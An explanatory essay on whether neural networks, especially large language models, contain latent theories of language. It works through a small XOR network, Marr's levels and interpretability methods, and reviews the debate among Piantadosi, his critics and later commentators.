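# Can theories be extracted from neural networks? What it means for a theory to be hidden in a black box

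## How a network can predict without explaining

A neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical weight, which is set by training the network on data. Some networks now predict human behaviour, such as the next word in a text or the option a person will pick, better than any theory scientists have written down. Some cognitive scientists infer that such a network must already contain a latent theory of language or of choice, one that is present although nobody has stated it. Others ask what that could mean, and whether anyone could extract the theory. The dispute depends on a few distinctions that are easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

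### How a network computes

Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function f. With inputs x1 to xn, weights w1 to wn and bias b, its output is f(b + w1x1 + … + wnxn). A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

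The bend that ReLU puts into the function matters a good deal. Without some such nonlinearity, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum. A lone unit that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold can do no more than draw a straight line between the inputs it accepts and the inputs it rejects. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that such a unit cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two hidden units fix the problem. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give this solution:

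- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to describe in words. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on, in which case the output unit subtracts two from the count. The hidden layer gives the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, so it discards which input was on, but computing XOR doesn't require that information.

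### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights above, but in practice a training procedure sets them. To train a network to predict text, engineers start it with small random weights and feed it a very long text. At each position, the network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This loss is about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1 and about 0.7 if it was 0.5. The training procedure, called gradient descent, uses calculus to find how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next word.

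A network's weights come to capture regularities of language, even though the training procedure contains no rules about nouns or verbs. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the training text contains "the cat gets fed" but never has "gets fed" after "dog". A model that only counts word sequences has no basis for predicting "fed" after "the dog gets". A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers that training can adjust, and the lists for "cat" and "dog" become similar because the words appear in similar contexts. What the network learns about "cat" therefore carries over to "dog", without a programmer writing a rule. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it produces.

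### Why a fully visible network is still a black box

The XOR network has nine weights and biases. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has 94 million, and GPT-3, from two years later, has 175 billion (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, 2023).

People call networks of this size black boxes for two reasons. The first is secrecy. OpenAI, for instance, did not publish the architecture or training data of GPT-4, so outsiders cannot study them. The second is that nobody can say how the network gets from a given input to its output, even when all its weights are public. In the dispute about latent theories, "black box" means a system that people do not understand in this second way, whether or not they can inspect its parts.

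Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers who study neural networks have access that other scientists can only wish for. They know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly, and can change any value in the middle of a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle at will. That physicist would still have to work out why it rains, just as researchers with full access to a network still have to work out why it produces its outputs.

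One could write out a whole neural network as a single enormous formula. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that the formula would be complete but argue that it would be useless for explaining why the network behaved as it did in a particular case. They call trying to settle arguments about a network by restating what it does at the lowest level the "re-description fallacy". Sceptics who say that a language model "just multiplies matrices" are right, but neither they nor enthusiasts can use that fact to settle whether the multiplications amount to a grammar.

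### Prediction and explanation

An explanation answers a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast explanations with an oracle's prophecies, which someone might reasonably trust because of the oracle's good record while still learning nothing about their subject. Someone who has only a network's predictions is in the same position.

The usual historical example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and had the planets move on circles that moved along other circles. Kodner and colleagues recall that this system, after much tuning, fitted the observations of the day better than Copernicus's Sun-centred system did when it first appeared, although Copernicus was closer to the truth. A worse theory can therefore make better predictions. The parallel with networks is limited, because astronomers could read Ptolemy's theory and criticise it circle by circle, although it was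 wrong, whereas nobody can yet identify the claims in a network that might be wrong.

Networks also often predict well for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Kodner and colleagues cite image classifiers that seemed to detect skin cancer but relied on the rulers and surgical ink marks in photographs of cancers. They found that a similar shortcut would work on BLiMP, a widely used test for language models made up of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. In two-thirds of the subject-verb agreement items they inspected, the verb is right next to its subject. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the first noun in the sentence. A network that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would therefore get a perfect score on these items, even though the rule fails for English sentences such as "the teacher says the students are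 late." Kodner and colleagues do not claim that the networks use this shortcut, only that no one can tell from the score whether they do.

On the account that Millière and Buckner favour for networks, an explanation would add a description of the parts that matter, what each does and how they work together, which would let people predict what happens when they change one of them. Philosophers call this a mechanistic explanation. Another kind of explanation shows that an event follows from a general law, without mentioning parts.

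### Marr's three levels

Much of the literature sorts explanations with a scheme from a 1982 book by David Marr, a British vision scientist. Marr held that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out those steps.

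*Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, uses a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds, and it should do so because addition follows from these requirements: buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till or how the customer groups them, and returning an item should cancel its price. At the algorithmic level, the register adds the rightmost digits first and carries when their sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors.

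The levels are only loosely connected. Marr (1976) described an earlier version with four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. He wrote that the problem generally determines the computation and the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, while the choice of algorithm depends on both. Someone who knows what a system computes may therefore guess wrongly how it does so. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add by carrying digits, but the network had come to use a Fourier transform, a technique that works with waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

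Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people know essentially everything there is to know formally about neural networks at the level of implementation. Knowledge is missing at the two levels above it, and a latent theory, if there is one, would have to be found there.

### Three things one might want to explain

Suppose a network reliably scores "she walks" higher than "she walk". A scientist could be interested in at least three different accounts of this, and people in the dispute often fail to distinguish them.

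One kind of theory explains the network. It would identify which units register that the subject is singular and how that information reaches the prediction of the verb. Another is a domain theory, a theory of what the network predicts. For agreement, it would describe what verbs agree with, in English and in other languages, and its truth would not depend on whether anyone had built a network. The last is a theory of the human mind, which would explain what happens in speakers when they choose "walks" and how children come to do it.

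Finding one of these theories does not provide the others. The researchers who found that the skin-cancer classifiers were relying on rulers explained something about the networks but learned nothing about cancer. A theory of a domain can also be separate from a theory of the mind. For example, networks predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, which people cannot do unaided. Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding those networks will teach biologists something new about folding, but it would not teach them about psychology. The distinction is harder to draw for language, because many linguists regard a grammar as a description of something in speakers' heads. Even so, a network might capture the patterns of English by means that no speaker uses.

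Psychologists disagree about this last step. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?*, a review article, describes two extreme camps. Enthusiasts think the success of networks makes the old theories of mind obsolete, and sceptics think it has no bearing on psychology. Both camps assume that nobody can interpret the insides of a network in psychological terms. The article disputes this assumption, and whether it holds depends partly on what researchers find when they look inside networks.

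### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts. The simplest method is to record activations, the values that units take on a given input. In the XOR network, h2 is above zero only when both inputs are on, which suggests that h2's role is to detect that case. Units in large networks are seldom this easy to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to decode some property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations probably contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might recover the word from the ripples,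 but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

To find out what a network uses, one has to change something and watch the result. When both inputs of the XOR network are on, holding h2 at zero changes the output from 0 to 2, so the network uses h2 on that input. Researchers also search for circuits, which are subsets of units and the connections among them that might be responsible for a behaviour. On the input (0, 1), the network still outputs 1 without h2, so the rest of the network is a sufficient circuit for that input, but it fails on (1, 1). A person can try every subset of two hidden units in a minute, but each further unit doubles the number of subsets.

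### How the question arose

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter first circulated in 2023, wrote that it could be hard to determine what goes on among a network's billions of weights, "even though the theory is certainly in there". Kodner and colleagues replied within the year, asking, "what does it mean for a theory to be hidden in a black box?" Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, connected that question to the idea that an explanation is something one can query efficiently. They used computational complexity theory to study whether anyone could query a large network that way.

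## The claim that language models contain a theory of language

The remark that a theory of language is "certainly in there" is part of an attack on generative linguistics, the school Noam Chomsky founded. Generative linguists try to state the rules and principles that determine which sentences are grammatical, and many think children are born with some of those principles. Piantadosi argues that language models have refuted this approach. That follows only if the models are themselves theories of language, competing with the ones linguists have written down.

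### Why a trained network might count as a theory

The argument has five steps:

1. Language models handle grammar better than any other system that anyone has built.
2. They do so by inferring structure that text does not show on its surface, because that structure helps to predict the next word.
3. Fitting a model's parameters to data is a way of comparing theories.
4. The weights of a neural network can express an enormous range of theories, so training amounts to a search through that range.
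5. A trained network therefore embodies the best theory the search has found, even if nobody can read it.

The evidence for step 1 is mostly test scores. SyntaxGym is a public collection of tests on constructions that linguists care about, such as agreement and nested clauses. When Piantadosi wrote, a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got nearly 90% of the items right. He complains that supporters of minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's theory, had apparently never submitted a grammar of their own to it.

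Step 2 concerns hidden variables, such as the structure of a sentence and the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. Listeners have some grasp of these halfway through a sentence, although the words carry no labels for them. Linguists' formalisms describe such variables, and a model that could infer them would predict better. Piantadosi compares this to theorems showing that one can sometimes, but not always, reconstruct the full geometry of a moving system from a record of only a few of its dimensions. In this comparison, text is a partial record of syntax and thought. He claims only that such a recovery is "not implausible", but he also cites studies that found tree structures in models' internal states, much like the trees that human annotators draw for the same sentences.

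An example from physics supports step 3. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r or as 1/r². One formula can cover both laws:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If α is 1, only the first law remains, and if α is 0, only the second. At a distance of 2, the first law predicts a force of 1/2 and the second a force of 1/4, so measurements close to 1/4 move α towards 0. The physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting a single number. Piantadosi concludes that there is no sharp boundary between fitting parameters and advancing theory.

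Nobody writes the candidate theories into a neural network beforehand, as he admits. Step 4 is meant to fill that gap. Combinations of simple units can express essentially any computational theory, up to the capacity of the network, so the candidates are all there implicitly. The drawback is that the fitted weights are hard to read. To illustrate, he rewrites the gravity formula in a less helpful way:

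F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((e^r)^r)

This is the same function. The denominator simplifies to r², because (e^r)^r is e raised to the power r², and the numerator equals αr + (1 − α), so the quotient is still α/r + (1 − α)/r². But someone who saw only the second version might take a while to work out which value of α stands for which law. Piantadosi then asks the reader to imagine, in place of the algebra, "a mess of billions of weighted connections between sigmoids to untangle and interpret". (A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that some networks use where others use ReLU.) He grants that the workings of such a network might be difficult to make out, "even though the theory is certainly in there". The passage is the same in his 2023 preprint, the version his critics answered.

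In the gravity example, the theory is "in there" in an exact sense, because a little algebra turns the opaque formula into the readable one without losing anything. Nobody has a readable version of a language model, so nobody can check that the weights are equivalent to it, and a version short enough to read may not exist. The example shows that a theory could be present in an unreadable form, but not that a language model's contents would look like a theory once simplified as far as possible.

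Piantadosi gives separate reasons for calling the models scientific theories. They are precise enough to run on a computer, which he says most of generative linguistics is not. They make predictions that researchers can compare with people's reading behaviour and brain activity. Scientists can also use them to test assumptions. For example, two network designs that are equally powerful in principle may differ in how well they learn to predict text, which is evidence about which design principles matter. Chomsky objected that a system able to learn anything explains nothing, like a physicist whose whole theory is "anything goes". Piantadosi replies that this might describe an untrained network, but a trained one carries out one specific computation.

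### Whether a theory can be hidden

Kodner and colleagues ask what it means for a theory to be hidden in a black box. They argue that even if every detail of a model were public, it would not work as a theory of language, because a theory has to explain and nobody understands well how the model works. They conflate two complaints. The first is that the models explain very little at present, which better interpretability could change. The second is that looking for a theory inside a device for approximating data is a "category error", and no discovery could change that. Their analogies support the first complaint better than the second.

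Their main historical case is Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which once made better predictions than that of Copernicus. They ask whether medieval astronomers would have arrived at a Sun-centred system if they had all assumed that a good theory was somewhere inside Ptolemy's. This is fair as advice about research but weaker as an argument about what networks contain. Ptolemy did have a theory, although it was false, so the case doesn't rule out that a network contains a theory of language, which might also be false. Piantadosi, answering other critics who had used the same example, grants that simplicity and explanation matter as well as prediction. But he adds that physicists test their theories against every rival they can think of, and he accuses generative linguists of having avoided this.

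The objection to the gravity example is more damaging. Kodner and colleagues point out that classical mechanics supplied both hypotheses before any fitting began. The fitting only chose between them, so it was a tool for testing theories, not a theory itself. This seems to be the analogy's weak point. The parameter α means something because a physicist put two laws into the formula, whereas nobody gave the weights in a language model a meaning in advance. Piantadosi notes that other fields have used statistical learning to infer laws from data for decades, so a machine can find a law before a person thinks of it. But such a law is useful to scientists when they can read it, and a language model's weights are hard to read without assigned meanings.

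The critics also offer their own analogy, from physics. Newton's laws determine how three bodies move under one another's gravity, but no usable general formula gives their positions at a later time. Physicists have had promising results with neural networks that predict the motion. Kodner and colleagues say it would be absurd to treat such a network as an alternative basis for physics, and equally absurd to let a language model replace linguistic theory.

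This assumes that linguists are in the same position as physicists, who already had Newton's laws and lacked only a quick way to work out the consequences. The two sides disagree about whether generative grammar is a theory of that standing. It is also sensible to ask whether the three-body network has come to compute anything equivalent to Newton's law of gravity. The answer may well be no, but someone would have to look inside the network to find out, so it is hard to see the question as a category error.

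Another of their arguments needs no analogy. To say what a language model has achieved, Kodner and colleagues argue, one needs a separate theory of language. Consider three sentences:

- I think she loves herself.
- I think she loves myself.
- I love herself.

English speakers accept only the first sentence. Chomsky's Principle A explains why. Roughly, a word such as "herself" must refer to the same person as the closest eligible noun in the sentence's structure. In the second sentence, "she" is closer to "myself" than "I" is. In the third, "herself" has nothing to refer back to.

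Test suites include items like these because linguists had already formulated the principle. They can also use the principle to find flaws in the tests. GPT-2 scores 100% on one set of Principle A items in BLiMP, the test of paired sentences, but a model could get the same score by matching the last word to the first noun. In another set, checking whether the verb after the pronoun ends in "-ing" is almost enough.

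The argument shows that people cannot recognise a theory of language in a network, or judge how good it is, without some theory of their own to compare it with. The network may still contain a theory, but the argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract something new from it. For example, a test built around Principle A can show whether a model behaves as the principle requires, but it is unlikely to reveal a principle that no linguist has thought of.

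In a postscript to the published chapter, Piantadosi agrees that nobody yet knows how the models produce grammatical sentences. He says his claims were that they do it somehow, that their way is almost certainly different from Chomsky's, and that it works very well. The second claim is in some tension with his admission. He bases it on the grounds that nobody built the principles of generative grammar into the models and that their representations don't meet its assumptions, such as that phrases always divide in two. But training might lead a network to something equivalent, and he acknowledges in the chapter that models may contain computations similar to the binding principles, which include Principle A.

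Piantadosi also argues in the postscript that a theory need not be intuitively comprehensible, as he takes the critics to require. He says there is probably no simple theory of why an IBM share has a particular price, or of why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on someone's eyeball, and language might be like that. He adds that physicists use quantum mechanics although nobody finds it intuitive.

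The quantum case doesn't help him much, because physicists can write the theory down, teach it and derive new consequences from it, and nobody can do that with a language model's weights. The share price is a better comparison, but it counts against the idea that the network contains a latent theory, because if no simple theory of language exists, there is nothing readable in the network to find.

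The two sides mean different things by "theory". Piantadosi likens language models to simulations of hurricanes and pandemics, in which scientists adjust the assumptions until the predictions are right. Kodner and colleagues reply that such simulations are tools, and that a theory is "our understanding of a mechanism". If a theory is a kind of understanding, then a theory that nobody understands is a contradiction. But the whole trained network is a theory if the word covers anything precise that yields testable predictions, and then there is no reason to search inside it for another. A latent theory, which would have to be something that people do not understand yet but could, fits neither definition well.

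### Built-in biases and human cognition

Both sides cite Marco Baroni, a computational linguist who argued in 2022 that neural networks are linguistic theories. Piantadosi relies on him for that claim. Kodner and colleagues point out that Baroni also describes networks as "not blank slates" and says they encode "non-trivial structural priors", which are built-in preferences for some patterns over others.

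An experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, which Kodner and colleagues describe, illustrates such preferences. The experimenters trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that two rules fitted equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and the other on linear order. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while some other designs learned the linear one. Because the data favoured neither rule, the difference must have come from the designs.

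On Baroni's view, part of the theory is present before training starts. This makes the claim that networks are theories easier to test, since researchers can compare what different designs learn from the same data. It also means that the part of the theory in the design is about how languages are learned, not about English in particular. A design that favours hierarchical rules embodies a hypothesis about learning, while the information about English is in the trained weights. Putting part of the theory in the design doesn't make that part readable. Kodner and colleagues describe the biases of current networks as poorly understood, even though engineers chose the designs.

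Katzir's *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* makes a different objection. It rejects the claim that the models are serious theories of what goes on in human minds, and better ones than generative linguists have proposed. Some of Katzir's examples, as Piantadosi reports them, are properties that all human languages supposedly share. For instance, no language seems to have a rule that makes sound sequences mirror themselves like palindromes. Words like "every" are also conservative, which means that to find out whether every dog barks, one has to check only the dogs and not other things that bark.

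A network could follow such patterns in English without explaining why they also hold in other languages. Piantadosi answers that there may be other reasons for them. Limits on memory could account for the missing palindromes, and some researchers have derived conservativity from more general principles. These may be good explanations, but people came up with them rather than reading them off a language model. He also argues more generally that Newton's laws are still science even though they do not explain why those laws hold and not others. That is true, but Newton's laws do explain many other things in terms that people can follow.

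### Grammar as a real pattern

The dispute continued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. They write that language models are not a complete theory of language, but that nobody has one. They list the linguist Chesi, whose work was the subject of a 2025 exchange in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, among those who share some form of this middle view.

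Futrell and Mahowald borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagines aliens that can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of atoms. The aliens could predict that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop without any notion that a person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Their predictions would be perfect, but their account of human behaviour would be very cumbersome. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires are "real patterns" because they let us predict a great deal from short descriptions. Futrell and Mahowald say the same of grammatical structure. The processes that produce subject-verb agreement in a network may be messy and may match the notion of a subject only roughly, but an account that left out subjects would be longer, less general and harder to use.

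Compression is central to this view. The digits of π have no known shortcut, so one has to compute a distant digit to find it. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144…, with 144 repeating, so anyone who notices the repetition can tell that the millionth decimal is a 4 without dividing further. Futrell and Mahowald, who take the comparison from Stephen Wolfram, suggest that language also has structure that permits shortcuts. This structure allows language models to predict text and linguists to write grammars.

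This claim is more modest than the claim that the network contains a theory. A grammar can be a good short description of what a network does even if no group of units corresponds to any of the grammar's rules. But linguists already have that kind of grammar, or could write one by studying speakers. It is a further question whether the network also contains something they have missed.

Futrell and Mahowald also discuss another argument that draws on Ptolemy. An astronomer can trace any path with enough circles upon circles, so the circles' fit to the planets reveals nothing about planets. If networks can approximate anything, their success with language may be just as uninformative. But the evidence suggests that networks learn some languages more easily than others. Kallini and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English that were equally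 predictable overall. One version shuffled the words by a fixed but very complicated rule. Another required a marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) away from the verb. The models learned real English faster than any of the altered versions. Their success therefore reveals something about how well the design suits English, though not which rules of English the models learn.

Ahuja and colleagues trained models on simplified English in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The models had never seen a sentence like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", yet they preferred it to the same sentence with "are". Futrell and Mahowald count this as evidence that the models learned the structure behind agreement. The result rules out the shortcut of making the verb agree with the nearest noun. But "key" is also the first noun in the sentence, so this example alone does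 not rule out agreement with the first noun, the shortcut that worked on BLiMP.

Futrell and Mahowald imagine an ideal discovery inside a language model. Many grammatical rules refer to c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree. Suppose one unit in a network is positive whenever the first of two words c-commands the second, and negative otherwise. Researchers could then conclude that c-command is useful for processing English and that a system can learn it without having it built in. They could also study how a network of simple units represents such an abstract relation. A failure to find c-command would be harder to interpret, because the method might be wrong, models might work without c-command even though people need it, or people might not need it either.

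Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment would come out so cleanly. Even in the ideal case, the researchers in the story know what c-command is before they start, so they find a known theory in the model. They would confirm a piece of linguistics, which is valuable, but they would not have extracted a theory that nobody had stated.

### Objections to the middle position

Rawski and Heinz, in a commentary on the article, call its middle position an illusion. (Heinz is also one of the three linguists who replied to Piantadosi in 2023.) They find it incoherent to treat strict symbolic grammars as dogma while insisting that grammatical structure is real, and they consider the second claim a truism if "real" means only what Dennett means by it. They would expect anything that deserved linguists' attention to help discover new phenomena, support conclusions about what would happen under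 other conditions, and explain in depth. They say that language models have revealed virtually no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical significance, and that the tests of the models' success depend on what linguists already knew.

Howitt and Lidz make a more specific case, based on what linguists call islands. Speakers cannot connect a word outside an island to a gap inside it. One can say "The engineers ignore the claim that humans need syntax", but not "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" The same restriction rules out sentences with a different structure, such as "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need", and it appears in unrelated languages. Syntacticians account for all these cases with one kind of representation, but according to Howitt and Lidz, language models do not connect them. Evidence that one construction obeys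 the restriction can even lead a model to treat another as exempt.

If they are right, a model may contain only a list of separate habits, one for each construction. Such a list could score well on tests that take the constructions one at a time, but it would lack the unity that linguists value in a theory. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite contrary evidence from Boguraev and colleagues, who changed the internal states of models and found shared structure among related English constructions of this type. The two findings may be compatible, because a network can reuse some mechanisms across constructions and still fail to extend a restriction from one to another.

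The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who also wrote a commentary, thinks Futrell and Mahowald ask too little of interpretability. By their account, he accepts the idea of real patterns but hopes researchers can go further and test which algorithms networks actually learn. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm but expect less tidy answers. They think researchers may have to accept answers that are a matter of degree, and that a sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there.

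In their response, Futrell and Mahowald make two concessions that change the dispute. First, they write that language models "do not replace linguistic theories", that the best account of what speakers know is still in the linguistics literature, and that anyone who wants to understand how language works in a model must use linguists' concepts or reinvent them. This is close to Kodner, Payne and Heinz's argument that a separate theory is needed. Second, they allow that a model might turn out to have learned the formal structures of generative grammar, which they say would be a striking victory for that school. If that is possible, Piantadosi was too quick to say that the models' way of producing grammar is almost certainly not Chomsky's.

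Futrell and Mahowald disagree most strongly with people who expect no theory at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, engineers would have solved that problem ages ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggested in 2025 that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald are more hopeful because linguists have found many useful patterns in the behaviour of brains, which are also complex. But those patterns describe parts of what speakers do, so Hinton, Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept them and still doubt that anyone will ever give a short account of everything a large network has learned.

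### Which premises of 2023 have aged

Researchers can now investigate whether a capable language model contains a theory, although secrecy still prevents outsiders from examining many commercial models. Kodner and colleagues wrote that researchers could no longer study the newest models from the inside as they had studied BERT, a Google model from 2018, because companies kept the details to themselves. But Futrell and Mahowald point to Pythia and OLMo, two families of models from non-profit organisations that have made the whole training process public. They also call the "black box" label overstated because work on the insides of large models has advanced.

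Piantadosi's description of the models has also aged. He wrote that language models were important because they learned only by predicting text, although he noted that many applications also used human feedback. Current systems go through much more training after they learn to predict text, and Futrell and Mahowald credit it with many of the recent gains in reasoning and conversation. This complicates the idea of a search for the theory that best predicts text. The final weights also reflect what human raters preferred and which methods solved problems, so a theory in them need not be a theory of language alone. A model trained only to predict text may therefore be better than the most capable model for studying whether language models contain a theory of language.

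In 2023, Piantadosi also cited the models' weak logical reasoning as evidence that a system can have grammar without robust thought. Today's leading models reason far too well to be examples of this, but the older models still are.

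## Five things it could mean for a network to contain a theory

Someone who says that a theory is "in" a neural network could mean at least five things. Take a network that has learned English agreement and so prefers "the keys are" to "the keys is". A linguist explains this preference with a grammar in which the verb takes its number from the subject. The network might contain such a theory in any of these senses:

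1. The whole-network reading: the trained network, with all its weights, is itself the theory.
2. The recipe reading: the theory is what the engineers started from, namely the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (what training rewards), the data and the training code.
3. The decoding reading: the theory's concepts, such as "plural subject", are present in the network's activations, and researchers can decode them.
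4. The algorithm reading: the network gets its answers by the steps that the theory describes.
5. The recovery reading: a short statement of the theory exists, and people could work it out by studying the network.

Evidence for one of these may be no evidence at all for another.

### The whole network

Psychologists argued about the whole-network reading long before large language models. In 1989, Seidenberg and McClelland presented a small network that had learned to pronounce written English words. They claimed it did so without a mental dictionary or rules of pronunciation. It was not obvious whether the network amounted to a theory of how people read.

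McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that such networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories. A program simulates a theory if someone states the theory first and then turns it into code. Here, training had determined how the network worked, and researchers would have to find that out before drawing theoretical conclusions from it. McCloskey still thought that networks could help people develop theories. He compared them to laboratory animals, because researchers can do things to a network that they could never do to a person. But biologists have evolutionary and physiological reasons to expect that what holds for rats will often hold for people, and psychologists have no equally good reasons to expect this of networks.

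Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, distinguished two ways of using networks. Researchers can use them as a kind of statistical tool for implementing a theory they already have, or they can draw from them a few general principles that apply in many domains and build theories from those. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, describes what this meant for the reading network. Seidenberg's broad claims were that people have no explicit list of words in their heads and that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and made-up ones. He also made narrower claims, for instance about the importance of word bodies (the "-int" in "mint"). He had some of these claims in mind before the modelling began, and others came out of it.

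This is a good defence of network modelling, but it gives up the whole-network reading. Seidenberg's claims are sentences, and a psychologist could accept or reject them without seeing the weights. Goldsmith says openly that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that the theory is in the article the scientist writes. He was answering Green (1998), who had complained in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that the units and connections of a typical network correspond to nothing known in the domain, whereas each of the two dozen or more rules in a recent Chomskyan theory stood for something. Goldsmith thought Green was looking for the theory in the network when it was in the article.

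Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, rejects the whole-network reading for today's models too. He imagines engineers building a perfect replica of someone's brain. The replica could judge sentences exactly as that person does, but Müller says it would be a masterpiece of engineering and not a theory of language. Linguists would have to study it from outside, as they already study people.

Müller also criticises an argument on his own side. Fox and Katzir (2024) denied that language models are scientific theories because the models lack features of the best theories, such as a distinction between what speakers know and how they perform. Müller replies that lacking such features could only make the models bad theories. Linguists in usage-based construction grammar reject the same distinction, and they still have a theory.

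Whether the whole-network reading is true depends on what one requires of a theory, so no experiment on a network could settle it. If a theory only has to make precise, testable predictions, the reading is true of every trained network, including those that predict badly. But if a theory has to help people understand why something is so, the reading is false of any network that nobody can interpret.

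### The recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through how networks learn, and they recommend that neuroscientists study brains the same way. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of vision research, describes a similar view that a network's specific computations simply emerge from its architecture, objective and learning algorithm.

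Lillicrap and Kording offer this as a way to understand networks. Ambridge and Blything (2024) made the bolder claim that language models are the leading theories of how speakers learn which verbs fit which sentence patterns. (English speakers accept "the joke made her laugh" but not "the joke laughed her".) They had found that a model's predictions matched students' judgements. Müller quotes them as saying first that "the model is the theory" and later that the code is a theory, since it spells out every assumption.

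Müller objects that this mixes levels. People know what the training code does but not what the trained network does, because that depends on a vast amount of data. He contrasts this with code that does reflect a theory of language. Linguists can write a grammar as phrase structure rules, and about two pages of code will turn it into a program that parses sentences. They know what that program does because they wrote the rules.

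One can test the recipe reading by looking for anything in the recipe about verbs. The training code contains nothing about them, and engineers can use much the same code to train a network on chess. The data contain plenty about verbs, but they are English sentences, which a grammar is supposed to explain. They are also too big to take in. Lillicrap and Kording remark that one could read a training set aloud to someone, and the listener would still not understand its totality. If the recipe were a theory of agreement, one would expect to be able to derive from it, without training a network, that verbs agree with their subjects, but apparently nobody can.

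The recipe may still be a theory of learning, which researchers can test by changing one part of it and training again. Misra and Mahowald (2024) found that models did better than chance on odd phrases such as "a beautiful five days" if the training text included certain other constructions. Müller allows that experiments like this could inspire linguists, who would then have to check the results against real speakers.

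Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in the Radboud University preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, deny that engineered networks are mysterious. They argue that engineers know a network's mechanism, its purpose and the function it is meant to approximate, because they designed and built it. Experts cannot always predict what a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which they understand. Guest and colleagues regard talk of black boxes as mystification that helps to sell "artificial intelligence". They say the part people do not understand is the data inside the network, and they compare networks to databases, which store data without embodying any understanding of the world.

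A blogger who writes as kripken (2026) replies with the example of a conventional chess program. An opponent may know that the program is meant to win at chess, and may have access to the machine it runs on, and still not know that it looks only three moves ahead. An opponent who learned this could prepare threats that take four moves. Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one unit should not be enough to understand thousands, and kripken answers that many units together can compute things that no single unit can. The XOR network is a small example.

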